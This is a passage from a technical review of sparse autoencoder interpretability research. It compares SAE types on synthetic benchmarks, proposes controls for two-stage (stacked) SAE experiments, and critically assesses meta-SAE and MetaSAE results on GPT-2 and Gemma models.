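The features in that test fired independently, whereas properties of text often occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso include both correlation and hierarchy in SynthSAEBench. Its standard data set has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active per input. To generate an input, the program:

1. draws correlated random numbers, one per feature, and activates each feature whose number exceeds a threshold set by its firing rate;
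2. gives each active feature a random strength;
3. switches off every child feature whose parent is inactive, and keeps at most one child of each parent;
4. scales each remaining child by the strength of its parent, then adds up all the feature vectors and a constant bias.

The hierarchy has 128 trees of 85 features each, which leaves 5,504 features outside any tree. Interference shifts a reading by roughly a fifth of a feature's strength, compared with nearly half in the previous test, so an encoder has a realistic chance of detecting the right features.

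Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45, using five random seeds for each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but they reconstructed poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed almost identically and scored somewhat below Matryoshka on recovery.

Some of the missing performance is recoverable in principle. The same researchers trained logistic regression probes, which are linear classifiers that learn from the true labels, to detect the 4,096 most common features in the activations. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.974. This score isn't exactly comparable to the SAE score, because it averages over features rather than latents, but the activations clearly contain information that the SAE encoders don't extract. Training the same probes on first-stage codes and reconstructions would show how much of that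 information each retains.

#### Missed and false firings

Raising the L0 increased recall and lowered precision. A second stage can correct false firings caused by interference more easily than missed firings. These false firings are usually weak, so a second stage with a lower L0 can drop them with little harm. A missed firing is a zero in the code, so the second stage needs evidence from other latents to restore it.

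The codes contain such evidence if the misses are random. Suppose that a parent latent should fire whenever a child latent does, but fires on only 80% of those inputs, at strength 1. A second-stage latent that represents the child can then also include the parent at 0.8, its average value on those inputs, which minimises the squared error. This supplies the parent even on the 20% of inputs where it failed to fire. Full absorption, as shown earlier, leaves no such evidence.

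This is a reason to give the first stage a slightly higher L0 than one would choose for a single SAE, though the evidence is indirect. *Sparse but Wrong* showed that too high an L0 also mixes correlated features, and no one seems to have tested the trade-off with a second stage. Shi and colleagues report in their survey that the L0 that gives the best decoder directions differs from the one that gives the most accurate firing. The best first-stage L0 may therefore depend on whether the second stage receives codes, where firing matters most, or reconstructions, which also depend on the directions.

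#### Conflicting rankings

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAE types on SynthSAEBench, with different results:

| SAE type | EV at L0 20 | MMCS at L0 20 | EV at L0 100 | MMCS at L0 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

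Matryoshka comes last here, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found it best. Training may be part of the reason, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added a separate loss for dead latents in each nested subset, which improved their Matryoshka SAEs, especially at a low L0. The scores also differ. With 4,096 latents, an SAE cannot reach an MMCS of 0.825 across 16,384 nearly perpendicular features, so Korznikov and colleagues must have used wider SAEs or averaged over latents instead of features. Until someone resolves this disagreement, a two-stage experiment should try more than one type of first stage.

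#### Correlation

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations between features, most SAEs explained more variance, but their F1 fell slightly. This fits earlier findings that SAEs mix correlated features into one latent. The number of independent correlation patterns made almost no difference.

Suppose that two latents have learned the tilted directions $f_1 + \epsilon f_2$ and $f_2 + \epsilon f_1$, where $\epsilon$ is small. A second stage trained on codes could undo the mixing. A decoder column with the entries $1$ and $-\epsilon$ gives

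$$(f_1 + \epsilon f_2) - \epsilon\,(f_2 + \epsilon f_1) = (1 - \epsilon^2)\, f_1,$$

which points exactly along the first feature. But training has no reason to find this column, since copying the two latents already reproduces the codes. A second stage trained on reconstructions receives the tilted vectors themselves. Reproducing them accurately means keeping the tilt, unless the two latents often fire separately and together in proportions that make another solution sparser.

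#### Matching pursuit

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested matching pursuit SAEs, which make repeated passes over the residual with the same set of directions and select one latent in each pass. These SAEs explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1 scores. When they increased superposition by reducing the number of dimensions, matching pursuit SAEs explained more variance but recovered features less well, while the other types explained less variance. The latents selected in later passes apparently fit the overlap between features rather than features that were present.

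*From Flat to Hierarchical* reached a more favourable conclusion with only 20 features: 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Matching pursuit was the only method tested that recovered both levels. So few features have much less accidental overlap to exploit, which may explain the difference.

This makes matching pursuit a risky first stage when superposition is high. Its accurate reconstructions would preserve more of the original information for a second stage trained on them. But its codes would contain many active latents that correspond to no active feature, and a second stage trained on the codes would treat these the same as latents that do.

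### Stable directions and unstable codes

Codes can also change from one training run to the next, even if the decoder directions stay the same. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, any encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs.

They tested stability on noiseless synthetic data built from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, using SAEs of the same width. They trained each SAE several times with different seeds and matched the latents between each pair of runs. The table shows the average cosine similarity between matched directions and the overlap between active sets, which is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

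| SAE | Squared error | Cosine between runs | Overlap with the SAE's encoder | Overlap with a separate solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| TopK with signed activations | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Signed, regularised, five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

With 40 active latents, an overlap of 0.113 means the two runs agree on only about 8 of them. The poor result for ordinary TopK is partly due to the data. Feature strengths in this test can be negative, but a latent with non-negative activations can represent only one sign, so an SAE built from such latents would need 8,192 of them to cover both signs of all 4,096 features.

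In the middle row, the directions were stable, but two runs still agreed on only about 26 of 40 active latents. When Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard method for finding sparse codes with a fixed dictionary, agreement rose to about 38. Most of the instability therefore came from the encoder. This suggests improving two-stage systems by keeping the first-stage decoder but calculating the codes with a better solver before training the second stage on them.

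Instability affects the two designs differently. If two first-stage runs both reconstruct an input with little error, their reconstructions must be close to each other, even if their codes differ. A second stage trained on reconstructions would then receive nearly the same data from either run, while one trained on codes might not. When the error is as large as 0.447, the reconstructions are no longer guaranteed to be close.

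Nelson and colleagues also identify a condition under which the codes become nearly unique. For any code vector $s$ whose active latents come from two codes that actually occur, the squared length should hardly change when the decoder is applied:

$$(1 - \delta)\,\|s\|^2 \le \|D_1 s\|^2 \le (1 + \delta)\,\|s\|^2.$$

If $s$ is the second-stage error in the code, the middle expression is the loss on reconstructions and $\|s\|^2$ is the loss on codes. When $\delta$ is small, the two second stages therefore penalise such errors almost equally. In the synthetic data, the ratio of the two losses typically differed from 1 by about 0.3 along the principal directions of error. The condition doesn't cover every case, because a second stage can spread its error over latents that never occur together in two first-stage codes.

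As with the boosted SAEs, agreement between runs doesn't prove that the true features were recovered. The five-step version has probably found the true directions, since it has almost no reconstruction error and its runs agree almost completely, but Nelson and colleagues did not compare its latents with those directions.

The improvement also did not carry over to real activations. On Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder had a lower squared error than TopK (0.148 versus 0.166), but slightly less overlap between runs (0.375 versus 0.398). Signed TopK had the highest overlap, at 0.631. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the five-step encoder is expressive enough but hard to train.

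### Controls for a two-stage test

A higher recovery score after the second stage has several possible explanations, and a sound experiment would need a separate comparison for each.

| Comparison | Alternative explanation for a gain |
|---|---|
| Single SAE with the second stage's width, L0 and sparsity rule, trained on the original activations | The gain comes from these settings, not from stacking |
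| First stage with random decoder directions | The second stage doesn't need a learned first stage |
| Second stage trained on shuffled codes | The second stage doesn't use co-activation |
| Same single SAE with different seeds | The difference is normal variation between runs |

The single SAE is the most important of these. In the colours and shapes example, it matched the second stage exactly. It should also train on as many inputs as the two stages together, or the two-stage system could perform better only because it trained for longer.

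Korznikov and colleagues provide three versions of the random first stage. In the first, the decoder directions are random and fixed, and only the rest of the SAE learns. In the second, the directions can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values. In the third, the encoder is fixed instead of the decoder. They recommend drawing the fixed decoder directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations, which makes the baseline stronger. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised the explained variance of BatchTopK with a fixed decoder from 0.43 to 0.57, compared with 0.85 for the fully trained SAE. If a second stage recovers as many features from the output of a random first stage as from that of a trained one, the trained stage's learned directions contribute nothing to the result.

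Shuffling randomly reassigns each latent's activations across inputs, independently of the other latents. Each latent fires as often and as strongly as before, but no longer tends to fire together with others. For a second stage trained on codes, this removes the only evidence about which latents belong together. Decoding the shuffled codes with $D_1$ gives a matching control for a second stage trained on reconstructions, leaving only the geometry of the decoder directions as evidence. In the colours and shapes example, a second stage could still find all six features in the shuffled reconstructions, because each reconstruction is still a sum of colours and shapes.

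Average scores can hide large changes between stages. If each stage recovers 1,000 features but only 700 are the same, the average stays the same even though the second stage has lost 300 features and gained 300 others. The experimenter should therefore put every true feature into one of four groups:

| | Recovered by the second stage | Not recovered by the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| **Recovered by the first stage** | Kept | Lost |
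| **Not recovered by the first stage** | Gained | Still missing |

The counts depend on the definition of recovery. Requiring a cosine above 0.8 excludes a composed latent such as "blue square", but not a latent that has the right direction and fires on the wrong inputs, so the definition should also require a minimum F1. For both designs, measure F1 against the features in the original input. Some features will also move between groups when a single SAE is retrained with a new seed, so only changes beyond this level are evidence that stacking has an effect.

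If the second stages use an L1 penalty, the same $\lambda$ can also produce a different L0 for codes than for reconstructions, because the two have different total variances. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* divided the reconstruction error by the variance of the data, so that an SAE with no useful output always had an error of 1. Doing the same here would make the penalties more comparable, but the experimenter would still need to adjust $\lambda$ until both second stages have the same L0. TopK avoids this problem because it sets the number of active latents directly.

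The whole experiment should fit into a few days on a single GPU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that an SAE for SynthSAEBench takes 15–20 minutes to train on one H100. A complete set for one seed would consist of nine SAEs: a trained first stage, a random first stage, a single SAE for comparison, and six second stages trained on the codes and reconstructions of the trained, random and shuffled versions. Five seeds would require 45 SAEs, or 11–15 hours at that speed. The code-trained stages would take longer because their inputs have 4,096 entries instead of 768.

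## A second autoencoder trained on decoder directions

A second SAE, called a meta-SAE, can also be trained on the first SAE's decoder weights. It learns to rebuild each decoder direction from a few directions of its own, called meta-latents. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, a 2024 forum post by Bart Bussmann, Michael Pearce and Patrick Leask, introduced the method, and Leask and colleagues published a fuller study in 2025. Training a meta-SAE requires only a trained first SAE, without any text or a language model.

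### One training example per latent

For each first-stage latent $i$, the meta-SAE finds a sparse code $w_i$ such that

$$d_i \approx M w_i + b_M,$$

where the columns of $M$ are the meta-latents' directions and $b_M$ is a bias. A reconstruction-trained second stage would receive the same data if its first stage had no bias and every input activated exactly one latent, at strength 1, with all latents equally common.

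How often a latent fires therefore doesn't affect how much it counts in a meta-SAE's training. In the earlier example of unequal firing rates, ignoring the common latent added 32 times as much squared error as ignoring the rare one, but in a meta-SAE's training data each latent is a single vector of length one. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that a meta-SAE is therefore likely to learn coarser latents for common concepts, and finer ones for rare concepts, than an ordinary SAE of the same width. Sampling the decoder directions in proportion to their latents' average activation would reduce the difference.

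The meta-SAE also has no information about which latents fire together. Ignoring the subtraction of means, the covariance of reconstructions is $D_1 C D_1^\top$, where $C$ contains all the evidence from co-activation. The covariance of the meta-SAE's data is $D_1 D_1^\top / m_1$, in which $C$ does not appear. If a parent and a child feature have perpendicular directions, a meta-SAE can therefore link them only after absorption has made the latents' decoder directions overlap.

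A meta-SAE describes latents, but its codes also imply a description of each input. Substituting the approximation for $d_i$ into the first-stage reconstruction gives

$$\hat{x} \approx M \sum_i z_i w_i + \Big(\sum_i z_i\Big) b_M + b_1,$$

so the activation of each meta-latent on an input is a weighted sum of first-stage activations. In principle this repairs an absorbed feature. A "starts with S" meta-latent would be active on "short" as well, because the "short" latent passes its activation on. But the description is much less sparse than an ordinary code. With about 42 active latents per input and four meta-latents for each, up to 170 meta-latents are active at once. A second stage trained on codes or reconstructions chooses its active latents separately for each input and can keep their number low.

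### Splitting "Einstein" into parts

Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents, which had been trained with an L1 penalty on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used the BatchTopK rule, with an average of four active per first-stage latent, so each meta-latent helps describe about 85 first-stage latents on average. Because 49,152 directions are a tiny training set for an SAE, they repeated the set 2,000 times. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions.

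The best-known decomposition is of a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. The table gives the activations of its meta-latents, as reported in the forum post, and the latent's cosine similarity to comparable latents in an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents.

| Meta-latent | Activation | Cosine with a similar latent in the smaller SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 | 0.39 |
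| Prominent figures | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 | none among the six closest |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | none among the six closest |

The parts are recognisable but approximate. Einstein worked on relativity and quantum mechanics rather than electricity, and the forum post suggests that these rarer concepts have no meta-latents. The capital E suggests absorption, since the "Einstein" latent encodes a spelling property that a general latent could have represented. A rugby latent likewise includes a meta-latent for words starting with R, along with ones for sports, sports leagues, activities and Ireland.

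Other decompositions are harder to interpret. A latent for the Android operating system splits into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and cities in California. The most frequently used meta-latent is active on 2% of all latents and has no clear meaning. It may represent an average direction that the other meta-latents don't capture.

### Tests of interpretation and steering

To test whether the decompositions are informative beyond chosen examples, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe each first-stage latent from texts that activate it. The model then described each meta-latent from the descriptions and texts of the latents for which it is active. Finally, the model used the descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents to pick that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected by chance.

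The four wrong options belonged to random latents, which makes the test fairly easy. "Science" alone would distinguish Einstein from four unrelated subjects. The test also leaks some information, because the model described each meta-latent from a set of latents that included the one to be identified. With about 85 latents per meta-latent, that one latent usually has little influence on the description, but it could be decisive for rarely used meta-latents. The result is good evidence that the meta-latents are related to the latent they decompose, but it doesn't show that the decomposition is complete or correct.

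The forum post also describes an attempt to use meta-latents to change what GPT-2 Small predicts about cities. Replacing the whole "Tokyo" latent with the "Paris" latent made the model place Tokyo in France and in Europe, with French as its language and the euro as its currency. Removing three meta-latents from "Tokyo" (cities, names starting with T, and Japan) and adding one for Romance languages changed only the language and the currency. The model still placed Tokyo in Japan and in Asia, but the gap in log probability between "Japan" and "France" shrank from 5.8 to 1.0.

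This is weak evidence that the parts of a latent can have separate effects on the model. The researchers found the successful edits by trying all combinations of the two cities' meta-latents, and no combination changed the country without also changing the language and currency. They could not satisfactorily explain one of the edits, which moved Tokyo to France by adding a meta-latent for the letters "-us".

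### Meta-latents and the latents of a smaller SAE

Meta-latents closely resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Many have no counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in the 49,152-latent SAE they came from, but often have one in the SAE with 3,072 latents. Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained only the meta-SAE's encoder. The meta-SAE still reconstructed the decoder directions almost as well as before.

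The swap supports their conclusion that latents in a large SAE are partly combinations of latents in a smaller one. It fits the results of stitching, their comparison of SAEs of different sizes described earlier. With stitching, they also found latents in the larger SAE that added information the smaller one lacked. One of these fired on "make sure" and had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with its nearest counterparts.

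A meta-latent and an ordinary SAE latent may not do the same job even if their directions match. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) notes that comparisons of directions, activations, effects on the model and verbal explanations can disagree. The forum post, for example, compares two networks of latents from the large SAE. One links latents that share a meta-latent, and the other links latents close to the same latent in the 3,072-latent SAE. Both networks have the same number of links, but only 28.92% of the links coincide. The meta-SAE therefore groups latents differently from the 3,072-latent SAE, even where the two have similar directions. Part of the difference may come from the method, since the first network depends on a sparse encoder and the second on a cosine threshold.

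A second meta-SAE, trained on the decoder directions of eight SAEs together, shows how a latent splits as an SAE gets wider. In the 24,576-latent SAE, a latent for "talk" had a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In an SAE twice as wide, it had split into seven latents. Most of these combined the talking meta-latent with others, such as "verbs used as nouns" for "talk" as a noun. The specific latents therefore seem to be made up of more meta-latents than the general one. According to the forum post, however, directions found in several SAEs appear more often in this training set, which makes the meta-SAE more likely to learn a separate meta-latent for each.

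### What the unexplained 45% leaves open

If the average decoder direction is close to zero, explaining 55.47% of the variance gives a typical cosine of only about 0.74 between a latent's direction and its reconstruction. The decomposition of the "Einstein" latent seems to be even less complete. If its six meta-latents were perpendicular unit vectors, they would account for only 37% of the squared length of its direction.

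The figure is still much too high for unrelated directions, so the decoder directions must share a lot of structure. With 2,304 random meta-latents in 768 dimensions, the four closest to a random decoder direction would explain about 5% of it, by the formula used earlier for random dictionaries. Copying 2,304 of the 49,152 directions and ignoring the rest would also explain about 5%. Fitting the meta-latents to random data would explain more, but not ten times as much.

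It is less certain whether that structure is composition. Decoder directions can be concentrated in some parts of the activation space without being sums of simpler features, and this concentration alone makes them easier to reconstruct. A stronger baseline would be a meta-SAE trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the real decoder directions, similar to the covariance-matched random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues.

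In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained meta-SAEs on BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs of equal width. The meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK decoder directions and 42% in the Matryoshka ones, and the gap grew as the SAEs got wider. Since Matryoshka's nested training objective reduces sharing between latents, some of what a meta-SAE finds comes from how the first stage was trained rather than from the language model. The match with Leask and colleagues' 55% is a coincidence. These meta-SAEs had a quarter as many latents as the SAEs they were trained on, so copying decoder directions alone would have explained 25% of the variance.

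The unexplained part could be error, further composition that four meta-latents cannot express, or content unique to the latent. The last possibility matters because of absorption. Suppose many child latents have each absorbed the same parent feature $f$, so that child $i$ has the direction $(f + g_i)/\sqrt{2}$, where $g_i$ is its own feature. If the whole SAE consists of such families, each with a different parent, a meta-SAE with one meta-latent per parent explains about half the variance. The other half is the $g_i$, which are real features, such as "short".

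In that case the latents can be divided further, so they are not atomic, but the meta-SAE has not divided them into their features. It has isolated what they share and dropped what makes each one different. A meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents has too few to represent 49,152 unique parts. The 55% is therefore better evidence that latents have shared parts than that they consist only of shared parts. The forum post similarly concedes that the residual in the Einstein example may represent something unique about him or may also be decomposable.

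### Are latents atomic?

Before the meta-SAE work, *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, another 2024 post, argued that the L1 penalty may lead SAEs to learn common combinations of features instead of individual ones. Leask and colleagues conclude from stitching and meta-SAEs that small SAEs are incomplete and the latents of large ones are often not atomic. They therefore see no single width that yields a unique, complete set of basic features, and they recommend choosing the width to suit the task.

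*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* defends the opposite hypothesis, that an atomic set of features exists and SAEs can recover it. If so, SAEs should recover a growing set of stable features as they get wider. The paper finds this pattern in SAEs trained on two large embedding models, and also finds that SAEs recover features at each level of a hierarchy.

A combination can also be stable, so stability is only weak evidence that a latent is atomic. In the colours and shapes example, every wide enough SAE under a strong sparsity rule would learn "blue square". Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents in SAEs of equal size had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.7, yet they still consider many of those latents composed. The growing stable set is therefore compatible with both positions. The meta-SAE results also don't rule out an atomic set that SAEs of the sizes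 tested didn't learn.

Part of the dispute is about what it means for one concept to contain another. The forum post borrows a distinction from philosophy between a containment model, in which "German" is literally a part of "Einstein", and an inferential model, in which "Einstein" is only related to "German" in a way that lets one infer "German" from it. A direction that contains a "German" component is consistent with both. The network may keep a separate "Einstein" feature and add "German" whenever it is active, and the SAE has combined the two. Or the network may use a single "Einstein" direction that lies close to "German" because the concepts are related. In the second case, splitting the latent would describe relations between concepts without uncovering smaller units.

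The same researchers don't regard meta-latents as the final units. A meta-SAE may also learn combinations, and one as wide as the first SAE would relearn the first SAE's latents.

### Would a small SAE do as well?

A commenter on the forum post raised two objections. The first was that a lossy meta-SAE might work even on an ideal SAE, if it could ignore rare properties without much added error. The second was that one could just as well describe the latents of a large SAE as combinations of latents from a small one, without a meta-SAE.

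On the first point, one of the authors replied that an idealised SAE would have no structure relating its features, so a meta-SAE would have nothing to find, but was unsure whether such an SAE was possible or even desirable. The training data also weaken the objection, because every latent counts once, so the loss penalises ignoring rare latents as it does common ones. But the reply depends on ideal features having unrelated directions. If a network places related concepts close together, a correct SAE would have structure too, and a meta-SAE would explain some of it.

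The author largely accepted the second objection. Sparse regression, which would fit each large-SAE latent with a few directions from a small SAE, would probably give similar results. The author saw the contribution as showing that latents are not atomic, with meta-SAEs as one of several methods that can show it. The author also named two practical advantages of meta-SAEs. They take less compute to train than a small SAE, and BatchTopK gives good control over the number of active parts. The compute advantage disappears if a small SAE is already available.

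The decoder swap described above supports the commenter. Directions from small SAEs did nearly as well, which suggests the meta-SAE is mainly a convenient way to find such directions. The experiments covered only two meta-SAEs, including the one trained on eight SAEs, both at the same layer of a small model.

### Penalising latents that are easy to rebuild

A meta-SAE trained afterwards can only diagnose composed latents. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, instead trains both SAEs at the same time and penalises the first for having decoder directions that the second can rebuild. If $\hat{d}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of direction $d_i$, the penalty for latent $i$ is

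$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|_2^2}{\tau}\right),$$

and the first stage minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_2 \cdot \frac{1}{m_1}\sum_{i=1}^{m_1} p_i.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}$ is the usual reconstruction loss with an auxiliary loss for dead latents, $\lambda_2$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\tau$ (written $\sigma^2$ in the paper) sets how quickly the penalty falls as the meta-SAE's error grows. With $\tau = 1$, the penalty is 1 for a direction the meta-SAE reconstructs perfectly and 0.37 for a unit-length direction it misses completely.

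Training alternates between the two SAEs:

1. For ten steps, the first stage learns from the language model's activations while the meta-SAE stays fixed.
2. For five steps, the meta-SAE learns from the current decoder directions.

With the meta-SAE fixed, the penalty pushes each direction by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{2}{\tau}\, p_i\,(d_i - \hat{d}_i),$$

which points directly away from the reconstruction. In the absorption example, $\hat{d}_i$ is the parent's share and $d_i - \hat{d}_i$ is the child's own feature. The push therefore rotates the child latent towards its own feature and removes the parent. To keep reconstructing the input, the first stage must then activate the parent latent as well, which uses up one more active latent.

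The push is strongest when the squared error equals $\tau/2$. For $\tau = 1$, that is 0.5, the error of a fully absorbed child. A direction that the meta-SAE rebuilds perfectly gets no push, because $d_i - \hat{d}_i$ is zero. A "blue square" latent that is exactly the sum of two meta-latents would therefore stay where it is, even though it has the highest possible penalty.

Other methods address the same problem without a second SAE. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) penalises high cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. A pairwise penalty can miss combinations of many directions. For example, an equal mixture of eight perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with each of them, but a meta-SAE with eight active latents can reconstruct it exactly. *C2R* (2026) argues more generally that penalties on decoder weights may destroy rare latents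 because they apply equally to all latents. Its own penalty grows with how strongly the latents activate. Levinson's method appears open to the same objection because it penalises rare and common latents equally, while the reconstruction loss does less to preserve the rare ones.

### Effects and costs on GPT-2 Large

Levinson tested the method on layer 20 of GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 latents in the first stage and 1,800 in the meta-SAE. The first stage had an average of 64 active latents per token, and the meta-SAE had eight per decoder direction. The baseline was an identical first stage trained alone for the same 100 million tokens.

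The main measure was the average size of the phi coefficient over all pairs of latents, which is lower when latents fire more independently. The table gives the change in this measure, followed by the change in squared reconstruction error.

| | $\tau = 0.3$ | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_2 = 0.1$ | −1.9%, +2.0% | −3.8%, +3.5% | −3.5%, +1.8% |
| $\lambda_2 = 0.3$ | −1.5%, +5.5% | −7.5%, +9.3% | −4.4%, +5.7% |
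| $\lambda_2 = 1.0$ | +3.8%, +13.1% | +2.8%, +19.6% | +2.6%, +13.5% |

Levinson selected the middle setting. With it, replacing the model's activations with reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 3.1%, about a quarter more than the 2.5% increase for the SAE trained alone. The strongest penalty made both measures worse, which contradicts the paper's statement that the effect grows steadily with $\lambda_2$.

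The 7.5% reduction also depends on an unusual baseline. The SAE trained alone had an average phi of 0.00227, while four other SAEs trained without the penalty averaged 0.00215, varying by only about 0.00001. The joint SAE's average comes to about 0.00210, just over 2% below the average of those four. That difference is still larger than the variation among the four, but the original baseline is further from them than the joint SAE is, and the paper doesn't explain why.

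A more basic problem with treating low co-occurrence as a sign of atomic latents is that composed latents can score better than the true features. In the colours and shapes example, the nine composed latents have an average absolute phi of 0.125, while the six true features have 0.2 because two colours or two shapes never occur together. Absorption also improves the score. In the earlier parent and child example, absolute phi falls from 0.40 for correct latents to 0.11 after full absorption. Levinson argues that the many weak correlations in a large SAE dominate the average and reflect blended features. He may be right, but the average cannot show whether features are blended.

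The joint SAE also did better on a test of verbal descriptions. One language model described each latent, and a judge model used the description to tell a real activating text from an altered one. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper reports this as a 7.6% improvement, which corresponds to a rise in correct answers from 61.5% to 62.4%. The joint SAE did better in 51.6% of matched pairs of latents. With 20,456 pairs, the average gain is clearly not due to chance, but it is small.

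Individual latents changed more visibly. The SAE trained alone had one latent for "too", while the joint SAE had one for excess ("too hot") and another for addition ("me too"). A latent for "let" became three, for suggestions, changes of topic and permission. Levinson regards these as evidence that the penalty separates blended meanings. But ordinary feature splitting would look the same, since a general latent would also fire together with each of its specialised replacements. The new latents weren't consistently easier to describe either. The original "too" latent scored 0.727, and its two successors scored 0.681 and 0.174.

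Levinson calls a latent more "atomic" if it fires in one kind of context, whereas Leask and colleagues call it more atomic if its direction has no simpler parts. In the "talk" example the two senses conflict, because the more specialised latents had more meta-latents. One could test the second sense directly by training fresh meta-SAEs on the finished decoder directions of SAEs trained with and without the penalty, then comparing how much variance they explain. Levinson reports co-occurrence and description scores instead.

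### Results on Gemma 2 9B

Levinson repeated the experiment on layer 23 of Gemma 2 9B, a much larger model, using an autoencoder with 65,536 latents, about 100 of them active per token. The setting chosen on GPT-2 Large raised the description score by 8.6% in a sample of about 1,000 latents, but also raised the reconstruction error by 8.2%. None of the other five settings clearly improved the descriptions. The effects on co-occurrence were small and mixed, and the scan used only 5 million tokens, compared with 35 million for GPT-2 Large.

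Some latents again separated into distinct meanings, such as "cookies" in baking and in web browsers. Levinson calls the results directional because the SAEs had not finished training. After another 300 million tokens at the chosen setting, the joint SAE raised the prediction loss by 0.180 nats, compared with 0.160 for the SAE trained alone. Gemma's own loss in this test was 7.12 nats per token, about twice GPT-2 Large's 3.47. The two models divide text into tokens differently, but a stronger model should not do that badly, so the evaluation may be faulty. The method ran on the larger model with a similar loss of reconstruction quality, but it is unclear whether it made that model's latents more atomic.

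## Two-level dictionaries in language models

Researchers have built several systems with two levels of latents for language models. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check a second stage against, so researchers judge these systems by reconstruction, by the model's behaviour, or by how well the two levels fit together. Two of these come close to a second stage trained on codes. Claflin's residual predictor takes the codes of a first SAE as input, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascaded Sparse Autoencoders Learn Multi-Level Visual Concepts in Multimodal LLMs*, trained a stacked SAE as a baseline for their own method.

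### What Claflin's second SAE receives

The residual predictor that Claflin uses is a neural factorization machine, a small network designed to model pairs of inputs. The second SAE receives a dense vector of 300 numbers from inside this machine, so it trains on neither codes nor reconstructions. To produce its input, the machine gives each first-stage latent $i$ a learned vector $v_i$ with 300 entries. In its standard form, it then computes

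$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\Big(\sum_i z_i v_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i (z_i v_i)^2\Big] = \sum_{i<j} z_i z_j\,(v_i \odot v_j),$$

where the squares and the product $\odot$ apply entry by entry. One more layer transforms $h$, and the second SAE trains on the result.

A latent that fires alone adds nothing to $h$, because every term contains two activations. The second SAE can therefore learn that "blue" and "square" occur together, but not "blue" by itself. With 250 active latents, 31,125 pairs are added into the same 300 numbers, so the pairs interfere with each other much as features do in superposition.

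### How much the second component adds

The sequential system's 23.4% error reduction, described earlier, was measured against an SAE restricted to its 250 largest activations. The restricted SAE had an error of 0.367 on held-out text, and the factorization machine lowered it to 0.281. Without the restriction, Claflin's first-stage SAE had an error of 0.136. The factorization machine therefore removed roughly 37% of the error that the restriction had added, and the remaining error was still about twice that of the unrestricted SAE.

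Training the SAE and the machine together gave an error of 0.162, compared with 0.275 for an SAE trained separately. Claflin concludes that joint training works better than adding the machine afterwards, because it gave an improvement of 41.3% rather than 23.4%. But the two percentages have different baselines, and the joint system's error is higher than the original SAE's error of 0.136.

Claflin also used a test by Gurnee to measure how reconstructions affect the language model. The test replaces an activation with its reconstruction and measures the change in the model's predictions as a KL divergence, then repeats this with a random error of the same size. The SAE's errors caused 2.99 times as much divergence as random ones, and adding the factorization machine lowered the ratio to 2.1.

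Nearly all of this improvement came from the machine's linear part. In the joint system, the linear part alone reduced the divergence by 50.9%, the interaction part alone by 8.6%, and the two together by 51.9%. Interactions between latents therefore added one percentage point. As with the reconstruction gain, the improvement mostly reflects a better decoder.

A control SAE trained directly on the residuals apparently reconstructed about as well as the machine, although Claflin gives no figures for it. If so, using the codes as input had no advantage over training on the residuals themselves, as boosting does.

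Joint training split the first-level latents' weight vectors into two groups, with average squared lengths of about 0.05 and 0.37, whereas the SAE trained alone had a single group near 0.4. Claflin argues that the short vectors belong to latents that specialise in combinations, citing a correlation of −0.987 between the squared length of a latent's vector and the machine's share of the latent's total weight. But that total includes the latent's weight in the SAE, so a shorter SAE vector automatically increases the machine's share, which largely explains the correlation.

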